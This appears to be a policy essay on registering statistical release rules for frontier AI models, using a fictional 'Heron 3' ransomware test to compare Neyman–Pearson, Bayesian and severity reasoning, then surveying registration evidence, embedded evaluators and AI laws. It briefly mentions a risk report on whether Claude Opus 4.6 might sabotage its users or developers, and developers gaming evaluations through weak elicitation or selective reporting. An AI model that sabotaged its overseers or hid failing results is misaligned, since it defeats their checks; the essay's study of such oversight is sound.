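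According to the likelihood principle, this can't be right. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if the hypothesis is true, and the principle holds that the evidence in the data lies entirely in how the likelihoods of different hypotheses compare. Under both plans, the data favor any given share of females over any other by exactly the same factor, so by this principle the plan for stopping is irrelevant. In a passage that Mayo quotes, the Bayesian statistician Dennis Lindley, following Harold Jeffreys, asked what things that "might have happened, but did not" have to do with an inference.

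Suppose two labs each test a model on 4,742 ransomware requests and record one failure. The first lab had planned 4,742 requests from the start. The second had planned 2,995, saw a failure, and continued to 4,742. By the likelihood principle, the evidence for the two models is equally good. But by Neyman's calculation, the first lab's false-go rate is 5% and the second's is 7.6%.

Both statements are true. Someone who has the full record of one model, and trusts it, learns nothing more about that model from the lab's plan. But a regulator deciding which lab's practice to allow should care about the plan, because labs that follow the second practice release dangerous models more often. Mayo (1996), in *Why Pearson Rejected the Neyman-Pearson (Behavioristic) Philosophy*, similarly argues that ignoring the stopping rule permits "systematically misleading results". The e-value described earlier,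 a likelihood ratio that a lab can check after every request, avoids the conflict because it depends only on the data seen and still limits the false-go rate.

### A prior and a loss

Bayesian statisticians can answer the executives' question directly, but they need more inputs, including a prior, which is the probability that the model is dangerous before the test. To keep the example simple, suppose that grading is perfect and that Heron 3 is either a dangerous model that fails once in 1,000 requests or a good one that fails once in 10,000. The dangerous model would have exactly one failure in 5,650 requests about 2.0% of the time, and the good model about 32.1% of the time. The result is therefore about 16 times as likely if Heron 3 is good. If the two possibilities were equally likely before the test, the probability that Heron 3 is dangerous is now 5.8%. If the prior probability of danger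 was 90%, it is now 36%.

With no failures, the ratio would have been 162 to 1, and the even prior would have given a 0.6% chance of danger. Both results pass under the plan.

The second input is a loss for each kind of error. It is better to release the model if

P(dangerous) × loss from a false go < P(safe) × loss from a false no-go

Suppose the executives think a false go is 50 times as bad as a false no-go. They should then release the model only if the chance that it is dangerous is below 1 in 51, or about 2%. With an even prior, they would release Heron 3 after no failures but hold it after one.

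Cox thought it irrational to act without considering both prior information and the consequences of being wrong. He noted that a Neyman–Pearson test takes both into account implicitly. For Heron, with an even prior, allowing one failure but not two makes sense if a false go is between about 1.6 and 16 times as bad as a false no-go. Executives who put that ratio at 50 have approved the wrong plan, and they could have found this out before the lab sent any requests.

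Before the test, a Bayesian lab can work out the best action for every possible number of failures and register the list as its decision rule. Its calculation after the test must then agree with the rule, unless someone has changed the prior, the losses or the model of how the data arise. So a Bayesian need not object to fixing the rule first.

The harder disagreement is over whose prior to use. An executive who thinks that only 1 in 100 such models is dangerous would put the chance of danger at only 0.6% even after two failures, and so would release Heron 3 with the same 50-to-1 losses. This prior is hard to disprove, and the company profits if people accept it. Alpha requires no prior, so a developer and its critics can agree on the false-go rate even if they disagree about how dangerous the models are.

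### How severely the test probed the claim

Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, use error rates to judge how well a test has probed a particular claim once the result is known, without assigning the claim a prior probability. A claim passes a severe test if the data agree with it and the test would very probably have produced data that agreed with it less if the claim were false. Suppose a student does extremely well on a hard exam. A behaviorist trusts the score because trusting such scores is rarely wrong in the long run. Mayo and Spanos treat the score as good evidence that this student has mastered the material, because someone who had not would almost never have done so well.

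The main example is a test of whether an average is above 12. The test rejects an average of 12 or less if the sample average exceeds 12.4. The sample average is 12.3, so the test accepts that the true average is at most 12, but this doesn't show that the true average is close to 12. If the true average were 12.1, a sample average above 12.3 would occur only 16% of the time, so the claim "at most 12.1" has a severity of only 16%. The claim "at most 13" has a severity of 99.97%.

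Neyman sometimes reasoned in much the same way. He listed deciding whether a test's failure to reject a hypothesis counts as any sort of "confirmation" of it among the uses of power. Mayo and Spanos refine this by using the actual result instead of the cut-off.

For Heron 3, the severity of a claim that the failure rate is below some figure is the chance that a model at that figure would have failed more often than Heron 3 did:

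| Claim about the true failure rate | After 0 failures | After 1 failure | After 2 failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | over 99% | 98% | 92% |
| Below 1 in 2,000 | 94% | 77% | 54% |
| Below 1 in 5,000 | 68% | 31% | 11% |

With one failure, the lab has good evidence that Heron 3 is below the danger threshold, some evidence that it is below half the threshold, and no good evidence that it is below a fifth. This breakdown is more useful to the executives than the word "pass", especially if they suspect real attackers will succeed a few times as often as the testers.

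These percentages are not probabilities that the claims are true. If nine in ten candidates are dangerous, the simple Bayesian calculation gives a 36% chance that Heron 3 is dangerous after one failure, even though the claim that it is below the threshold has passed with 98% severity. Mayo and Spanos accept this because they want to measure how well a test has probed a claim, not how probable the claim is. Executives who have to act on the result will probably want to know both.

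### A few releases, one of which could be catastrophic

Pearson expected practical people to object to talk of the long run because they would never run precisely the same trial again. Neyman replied that the long run can consist of tests that differ from one another. To support this, he invited doubters to make up a few hundred such problems on a computer, with at least 100 true hypotheses and 100 false ones. A lab that tests four models a year would need 25 years to collect 100 dangerous candidates, even if every model it tested were dangerous.

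Rubin objects that an average alpha describes the researcher and not any specific test. This objection is weaker against a registered release rule, because each test has its own alpha. Before the next test, a dangerous model has at most a 5% chance of passing, even if the lab never tests another model. The lab needs a long series of tests only if it wants the share of dangerous models that pass to settle near 5%.

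Whether the share of dangerous models that pass settles also depends on the errors being largely independent. Suppose a lab tests 20 dangerous models over several years, and each has a 5% chance of passing. In one case, the errors come from separate bad luck with the test requests. In the other, the lab uses the same grader every time, and there is a 5% chance that this grader can't recognize a certain kind of harmful reply. If it can't, all 20 models pass, and otherwise none do.

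| | Separate errors | One shared flaw |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of false gos | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of no false gos | 36% | 95% |
| Chance of five or more | 0.3% | 5% |

The average is the same, so alpha is still correct for each model. But the lab does not get the long-run error rate Neyman described, because it releases either none of the dangerous models or all of them. Such a lab can also learn little about its next release from a clean record. Shared flaws are plausible in AI, since labs reuse graders, prompts and safeguards, and the error that left Anthropic's filters off on its contractor platforms lasted almost a year. A lab can reduce the problem by changing graders and testers between models.

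Irreversible harm is a more serious problem for the long-run argument. A lamp maker who ships a bad batch loses money and carries on, so his average losses are a sensible guide. If a false go could kill a great many people, a good average over later releases would not make up for the deaths, and there may not be any later releases. The relevant figure is then the chance of making the error at least once, which is 64% for 20 dangerous models if the errors are independent and alpha is 5%.

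The lab can treat the 20 decisions like several attempts at one test and divide a 5% allowance among them, which gives each model an alpha of 0.25%. With a danger threshold of 1 in 1,000 and no failures allowed, this takes 5,989 trials instead of 2,995. Doubling the test is feasible, but a model that fails once in 10,000 requests would pass only 55% of the time unless the lab also ran more trials and allowed some failures. One lab's allowance also does not cover its competitors' releases, which can harm people too. If five labs each tested 20 dangerous models, keeping the overall chance at 5% would require an alpha of 0.05% for every test.

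A false go also counts the same toward alpha whether the model is just over the threshold or far above it. For a catastrophic danger, the lab has to account for the size of the harm in the plan, by setting a lower threshold or a smaller alpha.

### A minimum that judgment can only raise

Cox (1978), in *Foundations of Statistical Inference*, concluded that sampling theory (the tradition of Neyman and Pearson), likelihood and Bayesian methods all have some role. A developer can use all three. Under the registered rule, it does not release a model that does not pass. If the model passes, the developer writes an assessment of the actual result before its executives decide. The assessment gives the likelihood ratio, the probability that the model is dangerous under several stated priors, and how severely the evaluation tested the main claims. The developer can hold the model or test it further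 because of the assessment, but can't use it to justify releasing a model that did not pass.

Heron 3 failed once, and the rule and the assessment lead to different decisions if the executives have an even prior and think a false go is 50 times as bad as a false no-go. A strict follower of Neyman would release the model, because the plan counted one failure as a pass and included that outcome in alpha. A Bayesian with the executives' prior and losses would hold it, because a 5.8% chance of danger is almost three times what they can accept. Mayo and Spanos's method supports the claim that Heron 3 is below the threshold, but it does not specify how much severity a release requires.

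Under the combined policy, the lab holds Heron 3 while it sends more requests. If Heron 3 handles 1,253 more without a failure, the evidence would favor the good model by 50 to 1, and the chance that it is dangerous would fall to the executives' limit of about 2%. If it fails on any of them, the lab keeps holding it. A good model passes this extra test 88% of the time, and a model at the danger threshold passes 29% of the time. If the lab did this whenever a model passed with one failure, the false-go rate on the first attempt would fall from 2.3% to 0.9%, while the power would fall only from 89% to 85%.

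Heron 3 has already passed, so the new requests can only count against it. They do not give a dangerous model another chance to pass, as extending a failed test would.

The disagreement can also run the other way. Suppose Heron 3 had failed twice, and the executives had believed beforehand that only one in ten such models was dangerous and that a false go was 10 times as bad as a false no-go. The chance of danger would be 6.4%, below their limit of 9.1%, so a Bayesian who shared their views would release the model. The registered rule requires the lab to hold it, and under the combined policy the lab does. If the executives' prior is honest and accurate, this is a mistake, and users go without a good model until the lab has run the second attempt. The lab accepts this delay because outsiders cannot tell an honest prior of one in ten from one that somebody chose after counting two failures.

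## Making the commitment one that others can check

A release rule does little good if the lab can quietly drop it when the result is unwelcome. The lab's incentive to drop the rule grows with how much it would gain from the release, and this incentive can be roughly estimated.

### The temptation to test a dangerous model

Take a developer that is sure its new model is dangerous. The test costs $5 million, a release is worth $1 billion, and the rule has an alpha of 5%. A 5% chance of $1 billion is worth $50 million on average, so the developer can expect to gain $45 million by testing the model anyway. Testing such a model pays whenever

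alpha × value of release > cost of test

With these figures, alpha must be at most 5/1,000, or 0.5%, to remove the temptation.

Tetenov (2016), in *An economic theory of statistical testing*, derived this limit for drug approval. In his model, a company knows whether its drug deserves approval but the regulator doesn't, and the regulator commits to a test beforehand. The regulator can keep out every undeserving drug by setting alpha to the cost of the trial divided by the company's gain from approval. *A model of multiple hypothesis testing* (2021) explains that this gives an economic reason for limiting alpha, since a regulator that wants the best result in the worst case has to make testing unprofitable for every company with an undeserving drug. For an average late-stage drug trial, Tetenov puts the limit at about 15%, because these trials are expensive compared with the gain.

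The same alpha can work well for one product and badly for another. Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2022), in *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing*, give the example of a trial that costs $10 million and has an alpha of 5% and a power of 80%. If approval brings in $100 million, a company with a useless drug loses $5 million on average by running the trial, so only companies with effective drugs apply. If approval brings in $1 billion, the same company gains $40 million on average. In that case, if there were 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs would be useless.

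Frontier AI is closer to the second case, because its tests cost little compared with the value of a release. Suppose each of Heron's requests costs $100 to write and grade, and the release is worth $1 billion. Adding requests raises the test's cost and lowers alpha, so the temptation disappears at about 7,230 requests with no failures allowed. That test costs $723,000 and has an alpha of 0.07%. A good model, which fails once in 10,000 requests, would pass it only 49% of the time, so the lab would want a larger test that allows a few failures.

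The limit deters only developers that are certain their model is dangerous, and few are. With alpha at 0.5% and power at 80%, a developer that thinks its model has a 1% chance of being safe still expects to gain about $8 million from the $5 million test.

The choice of alpha can allow for such developers. A developer that cares about profit pays for the test only if its model's chance of passing is at least the test's cost divided by the value of passing, here 0.5%. The chance that the model is dangerous and passes is at most alpha. So among the models that pass, the share that are dangerous is at most alpha divided by 0.5%. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) recommends setting alpha for drugs at about a quarter of cost over value, which keeps that share to 25%. For the AI developer, this means an alpha of 0.125%. Keeping the share to 5% would require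 an alpha of 0.025%.

A developer reveals something about its own beliefs by paying for a test, so this calculation, unlike the Bayesian one for Heron 3, doesn't need anyone to state a prior. But the developer reveals very little if the test is cheap. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) points out that the share of bad products among those approved depends on both what the companies privately believe and what they stand to gain.

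The same approach works for tests that can stop at any time. Chugg, Ghosh and Ramdas (2026), in *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation*, show how a regulator can grant rewards in stages as the evidence grows, without making a bad product profitable. Each reward is divided by the e-value needed to earn it, and the results must add up to no more than the cost of entry. Suppose a limited release is worth $50 million and a general release adds $950 million. The lab could begin the limited release when its likelihood ratio reaches 20 and the general release when it reaches 380, because

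50/20 + 950/380 = 2.5 + 2.5 = 5

which is the cost of the test in millions. In the ransomware test, a ratio of 380 takes 6,597 requests without a failure, compared with 3,327 for a ratio of 20.

These models assume that nobody can release a product without passing the test, and that the regulator knows roughly what the test costs and what the release is worth. They also leave out the company's losses after a release. If a developer expected to lose $900 million from lawsuits and departing customers after releasing a dangerous model, the release would be worth only $100 million to it, and an alpha of 5% would be strict enough. Liability can therefore replace some of the strictness, though not for harms larger than the company could pay for.

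Bates and colleagues also assume that the company can't secretly influence the result. This assumption fits AI badly too, because an AI developer runs most of its own tests. It can put little effort into elicitation, or run several tests and report only the one that went well.

### When the developer chooses what to report

The economists Maximilian Kasy and Jann Spiess model this last problem in *Optimal Pre-Analysis Plans*. An analyst, such as a drug company, wants a regulator's approval and decides which results to show it. The analyst can't forge a result but can leave one out, and the regulator can't tell whether a missing result was hidden or never existed.

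Suppose a lab can run five hacking tests, each with an alpha of 5%, and some may break down for innocent reasons. If the regulator accepts whichever test the lab chooses to report, a dangerous model has a 23% chance of release. If the regulator insists on all five, a single broken server can block a safe model. Kasy and Spiess show that the regulator does best by having the analyst choose a valid test before seeing the data, then assuming the worst about any result the analyst promised but did not report. The lab might name the third test because it knows that test runs reliably. Alpha is then 5% again, and a breakdown is less likely to block a safe model.

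A regulator can't get the same protection from suspicion alone. *Identification Design* (2025) studies a related case where a researcher chooses what kind of data a policymaker will see. Even a policymaker who knows exactly what the researcher wants can't use that knowledge there to narrow down the truth further.

The plan works in this model because the regulator reads it and treats a missing result as a failure. In practice, someone has to do both, and in other fields often nobody does.

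### What registration has achieved in other fields

Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. In late 2015, Ben Goldacre and colleagues at Oxford began the COMPare project to see whether published results matched the registered plans. For six weeks they checked every trial published in five top journals, 67 in all, against its registry entry or protocol. On average, the papers correctly reported 76% of the main outcomes specified in advance and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added about five new outcomes per trial without saying they were new.

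The team found problems worth a correction letter in 58 of the 67 trials. It sent a letter about each one, and the journals published 23 of them, after a median delay of 99 days. All five journals had endorsed reporting guidelines that forbid such undeclared changes. The plans had been public, but the journals had not made sure that the papers followed them.

Registration may still have changed medicine a great deal. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) looked at 55 large trials of heart drugs and dietary supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, when the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov opened, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Twelve of the later trials found a benefit on some other heart-related outcome, which researchers without a registered plan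 could have presented as the main result.

The two periods being compared differed in more than registration. Better routine care, for example, left new drugs less room to help. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out some explanations, since the share of trials that used a placebo had not changed and industry funding made no difference. Still, a fall from 57% to 8% is probably too large to attribute to registration alone.

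Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) compared plans with papers for 27 studies that had earned a pre-registration badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Only two had followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed all its deviations and nine disclosed none. The deviations mostly concerned sample sizes, exclusions and statistical analysis, choices that change an error rate. Olmo van den Akker and colleagues later compared 193 pre-registered psychology studies with 193 similar ones that were not pre-registered. They found about as many positive results in both groups, although the pre-registered studies usually had larger samples.

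In a Registered Report, a journal reviews the study plan, agrees to publish the study whatever it finds, and then has reviewers check the paper against the plan. Anne Scheel and colleagues (2021) found that 44% of 71 Registered Reports in psychology confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of 152 ordinary papers. Some of the gap may exist because researchers choose this format for ideas they doubt. The format also removes the reward for a positive result, so the checking can't explain the whole gap.

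Abel Brodeur and colleagues (2024) looked for p-hacking in 15,992 test statistics from randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals. P-hacking means adjusting an analysis until the result is significant, and it leaves a suspicious cluster of results just past the usual cut-off. Registration alone made no detectable difference, often because the entry was too vague to rule anything out. There were signs of less p-hacking when researchers had also filed a detailed analysis plan.

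If nobody compares the plan with the report, registration mainly leaves evidence that someone could use later. That has some value, since COMPare could not have checked trial reports against their plans without the registries. But a lab that expects nobody to check has little reason to follow its plan when the result is unwelcome.

### Who could do the comparing

An outsider who wants to check a release against its plan needs the plan, the raw results and the right to publish any discrepancy. Journals could in principle get all three from their authors. In AI, the nearest equivalents to journals are evaluators who work inside the labs, outside reviewers of risk reports, and regulators.

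According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR began receiving "employee-like access" to the company in October. The evaluators must not hold equity in Anthropic. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* that there are six evaluators and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish.

However, Anthropic can redact the reviewers' evidence. The team's first report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions.

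A registered rule would make such a report far more useful. If the public already knew the rule, METR would only need to publish whether the results met it, and a competitor would learn almost nothing from that. Without a rule, readers have to trust both METR's reading of evidence they can't see and its judgment of how much risk is acceptable.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised similar access in September 2026. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Their terms are narrower than Altman's promise. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of access to a few models and selected internal evaluations, and says this is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves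 the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce accepts no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

One of these terms bars Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This would be a serious obstacle to checking a release, because every model is internal until the company releases it. If a model failed its registered test, an evaluator under this term couldn't tell the public while the company was deciding what to do.

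Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people working inside OpenAI for four months. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, was glad that credible groups were inside at all but judged that the program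 did not meet Altman's commitment. These critics checked a promise much as COMPare checked trials, and they could do so because "employee-like access" is specific enough for others to tell when it hasn't been provided.

OpenAI's first assessments cover alignment and safeguards during training and internal use, so none of them checks a release decision against a plan. But people who can already read training records and evaluation results would need only the plan to make that check.

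Outside reviewers can correct a company's risk report, but often too late to affect the release. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's February report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers. Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the revision and published an account of how its two reviews differed. By the time that account came out in March, the model had been on sale for weeks.

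Since August 2026, the European Union's AI Office has been able to demand documents from companies, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that the office still can't easily see the value judgments inside a safety claim. When OpenAI tested Astra's capabilities, it counted a refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This makes the test less likely to miss a danger and more likely to raise a false alarm. Martino Lena finds the choice defensible, but nothing marks it as a choice about which error to prefer. She wants the office to keep a public list of where such judgments arise, so that companies have to explain theirs. A registered plan would record many of the same judgments, with the advantage that the company makes them before it knows how they will affect the result.

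### What the rules require before a release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places most of its duties on companies that develop the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they define thresholds for catastrophic capabilities, assess whether a model has reached them, and review those assessments when deciding whether to deploy. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

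The law does not prescribe a threshold, a test or a cut-off, and it requires the company to hold back a model that reaches the company's own threshold only if the framework commits the company to doing so. A company that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, so it can loosen a threshold, release a model and explain the change afterwards. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have followed a similar approach.

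The EU's code of practice goes further. It is voluntary, but signing it is the simplest way for a company to show that it complies with the AI Act. If a company signs, its framework must include acceptance criteria for each major risk. These are normally measurable risk tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one the model has not reached. The company must explain how it will use the tiers to decide whether the risk is acceptable, apply them with a safety margin, and not go ahead if the risk is unacceptable. It must also give the AI Office a report justifying the release, normally before the model goes on the market.

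This has most of the parts of a decision rule, but the company writes the criteria, and the code doesn't require it to fix the test, the number of trials or the cut-off before seeing the results. The company can still use its judgment to turn a score into a tier, and if it does, nobody can calculate alpha. Company frameworks suggest that most developers will use this freedom. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it examined below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that most relied on phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate".

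Both sets of rules would help enforce a decision rule if a company chose to adopt one. If the Heron lab wrote its plan into its framework, releasing a model after two failures would violate SB 53 and carry a penalty of up to $1 million. That is small compared with a $1 billion release, but it gives the lab a reason to keep the framework vague, because vague commitments are harder to violate.

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stronger rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He outlined a law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier. Governments could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. The wait is fixed in advance, but its length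 does not depend on the evaluation results. The outline does not require companies to register a cut-off and the action that follows from each result.

In June, Amodei had called for governments to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, as they do with aircraft. Such a law would need a decision rule, or at least a standard from which to derive one. Whoever wrote the standard would face the same choices as Heron's lab, including which error to limit and how strictly.

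### Five commitments and their costs

A lab could make the following commitments now, without waiting for a law. Each closes a gap that other fields or AI companies have already encountered.

| Commitment | What the Heron lab would promise | What it prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dated deposit | An independent registry receives the full plan before anyone sees a graded result | A lab writing the rule to fit the result |
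| Named custodian | A named outside body holds the plan, receives the raw results, and publishes whether they met the rule | A plan that nobody compares with the report |
| Published deviations | The system card lists every deviation, its date, and whether anyone had seen the grades by then | Undisclosed changes like those in psychology |
| Blocked by default | The model stays unreleased unless the custodian confirms that it passed | A failed test that leads only to discussion |
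| Notice of changes | The lab announces a looser threshold 60 days before using it | A threshold that moves while a release is pending |

The deposit takes little extra work, because a lab has to make most of the choices in a plan anyway to run the test. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, similarly argues that companies already have the information they would give governments before a training run, and that writing it up costs a small fraction of what the run costs. Belfield suggests sharing commercially sensitive details, including release dates and expected abilities, only with trusted bodies such as governments. A lab can likewise restrict access to sensitive details by sealing parts of its deposit.

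Using a custodian takes more resources. The custodian needs secure systems, staff who can find the holes in a plan, and enough independence to announce that a client has broken its word. Few organizations qualify, and one candidate, METR, already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. A custodian that depends on a lab for future access may hesitate to embarrass that lab. The lab can make such hesitation easier to detect by publicly naming the custodian and the date its verdict is due, so that outsiders have reason for concern if no verdict appears by then.

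Publishing deviations takes little effort but can be embarrassing, and under SB 53 might amount to admitting a violation. A lab that discloses replacing 1,000 lost replies should not be worse off than one that never mentions them. Regulators could reduce this problem by not penalizing labs for promptly disclosing changes that they made before seeing any grades, or that could only have made release harder.

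Blocking a release by default is expensive when the model is good. Suppose Heron 3 would earn $1 billion over a year and a second attempt takes a month. A model that fails once in 10,000 requests has an 11% chance of failing the first attempt. The month's delay would cost about $83 million in lost sales, so the average loss is about $9 million. The model has about a 1.2% chance of failing both attempts, and losing the release altogether adds another $12 million to the average loss. The rule therefore costs the lab about 2% of a good model's value on average, which is more than the test costs. The lab can lower this figure by running more trials.

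Advance notice can cost even more if an old threshold turns out to be badly wrong. Waiting sixty days would cost the lab about $164 million on the same release. The lab loses this money only when it wants to release a model that its current rule forbids, which is also when outsiders have the most reason to ask for time to object.

### If competitors do not follow

The most common objection to such commitments is that a lab making them alone will fall behind, because its rivals will release first and win the customers, and the world may then depend on models from the least careful companies. Anthropic gave a similar reason when it dropped its promise to pause. Competition also increases the temptation in the incentive models, because a release worth $1 billion today may be worth much less after a rival's launch.

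The objection hardly applies to the first three commitments. A lab can deposit a plan, give a custodian the results and publish deviations without delaying a release, so it would need another reason to refuse.

Amodei argues that careful companies can also lead others to be more careful. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to let the companies they turned down know why, and he reports that those companies then take more interest in the practice. Embedded evaluators are a partial example. Altman promised them in response to Anthropic's pledge, and OpenAI had begun a program within about two months, but with less access than he had promised. Rivals may copy an announcement more readily than they take on the harder work of carrying it out, which is another reason to make commitments specific enough to check.

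A lab could register a condition about competitors for the two commitments that can delay a release. For example, it might allow itself to release a model that failed if a rival is already selling one that did no better on the same test, provided the custodian runs both tests. This is risky because a second dangerous model can add to the harm, and two labs with such conditions could each use the other's release as an excuse for its own.

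A law that binds every large developer would remove most of the disadvantage. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes requiring all frontier developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators, and a legislature could add registered release rules to those requirements. The law would not bind developers in other countries. To address that gap, Amodei proposes that the United States seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. Labs could also agree on rules among themselves, but competition law may limit what rivals can tell each other about unreleased products. Belfield notes that companies can largely avoid this problem by giving the information to a government instead of a select group of competitors.

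A lab that believes it would lose too much ground to competitors by blocking a release on its own can still deposit its plan and publish what the plan would have required. If it then releases a model that failed, it has to state publicly that it did so because of competition. Legislators would have a record of how often that happens, which they would need to judge whether the law should take the release decision away from labs.
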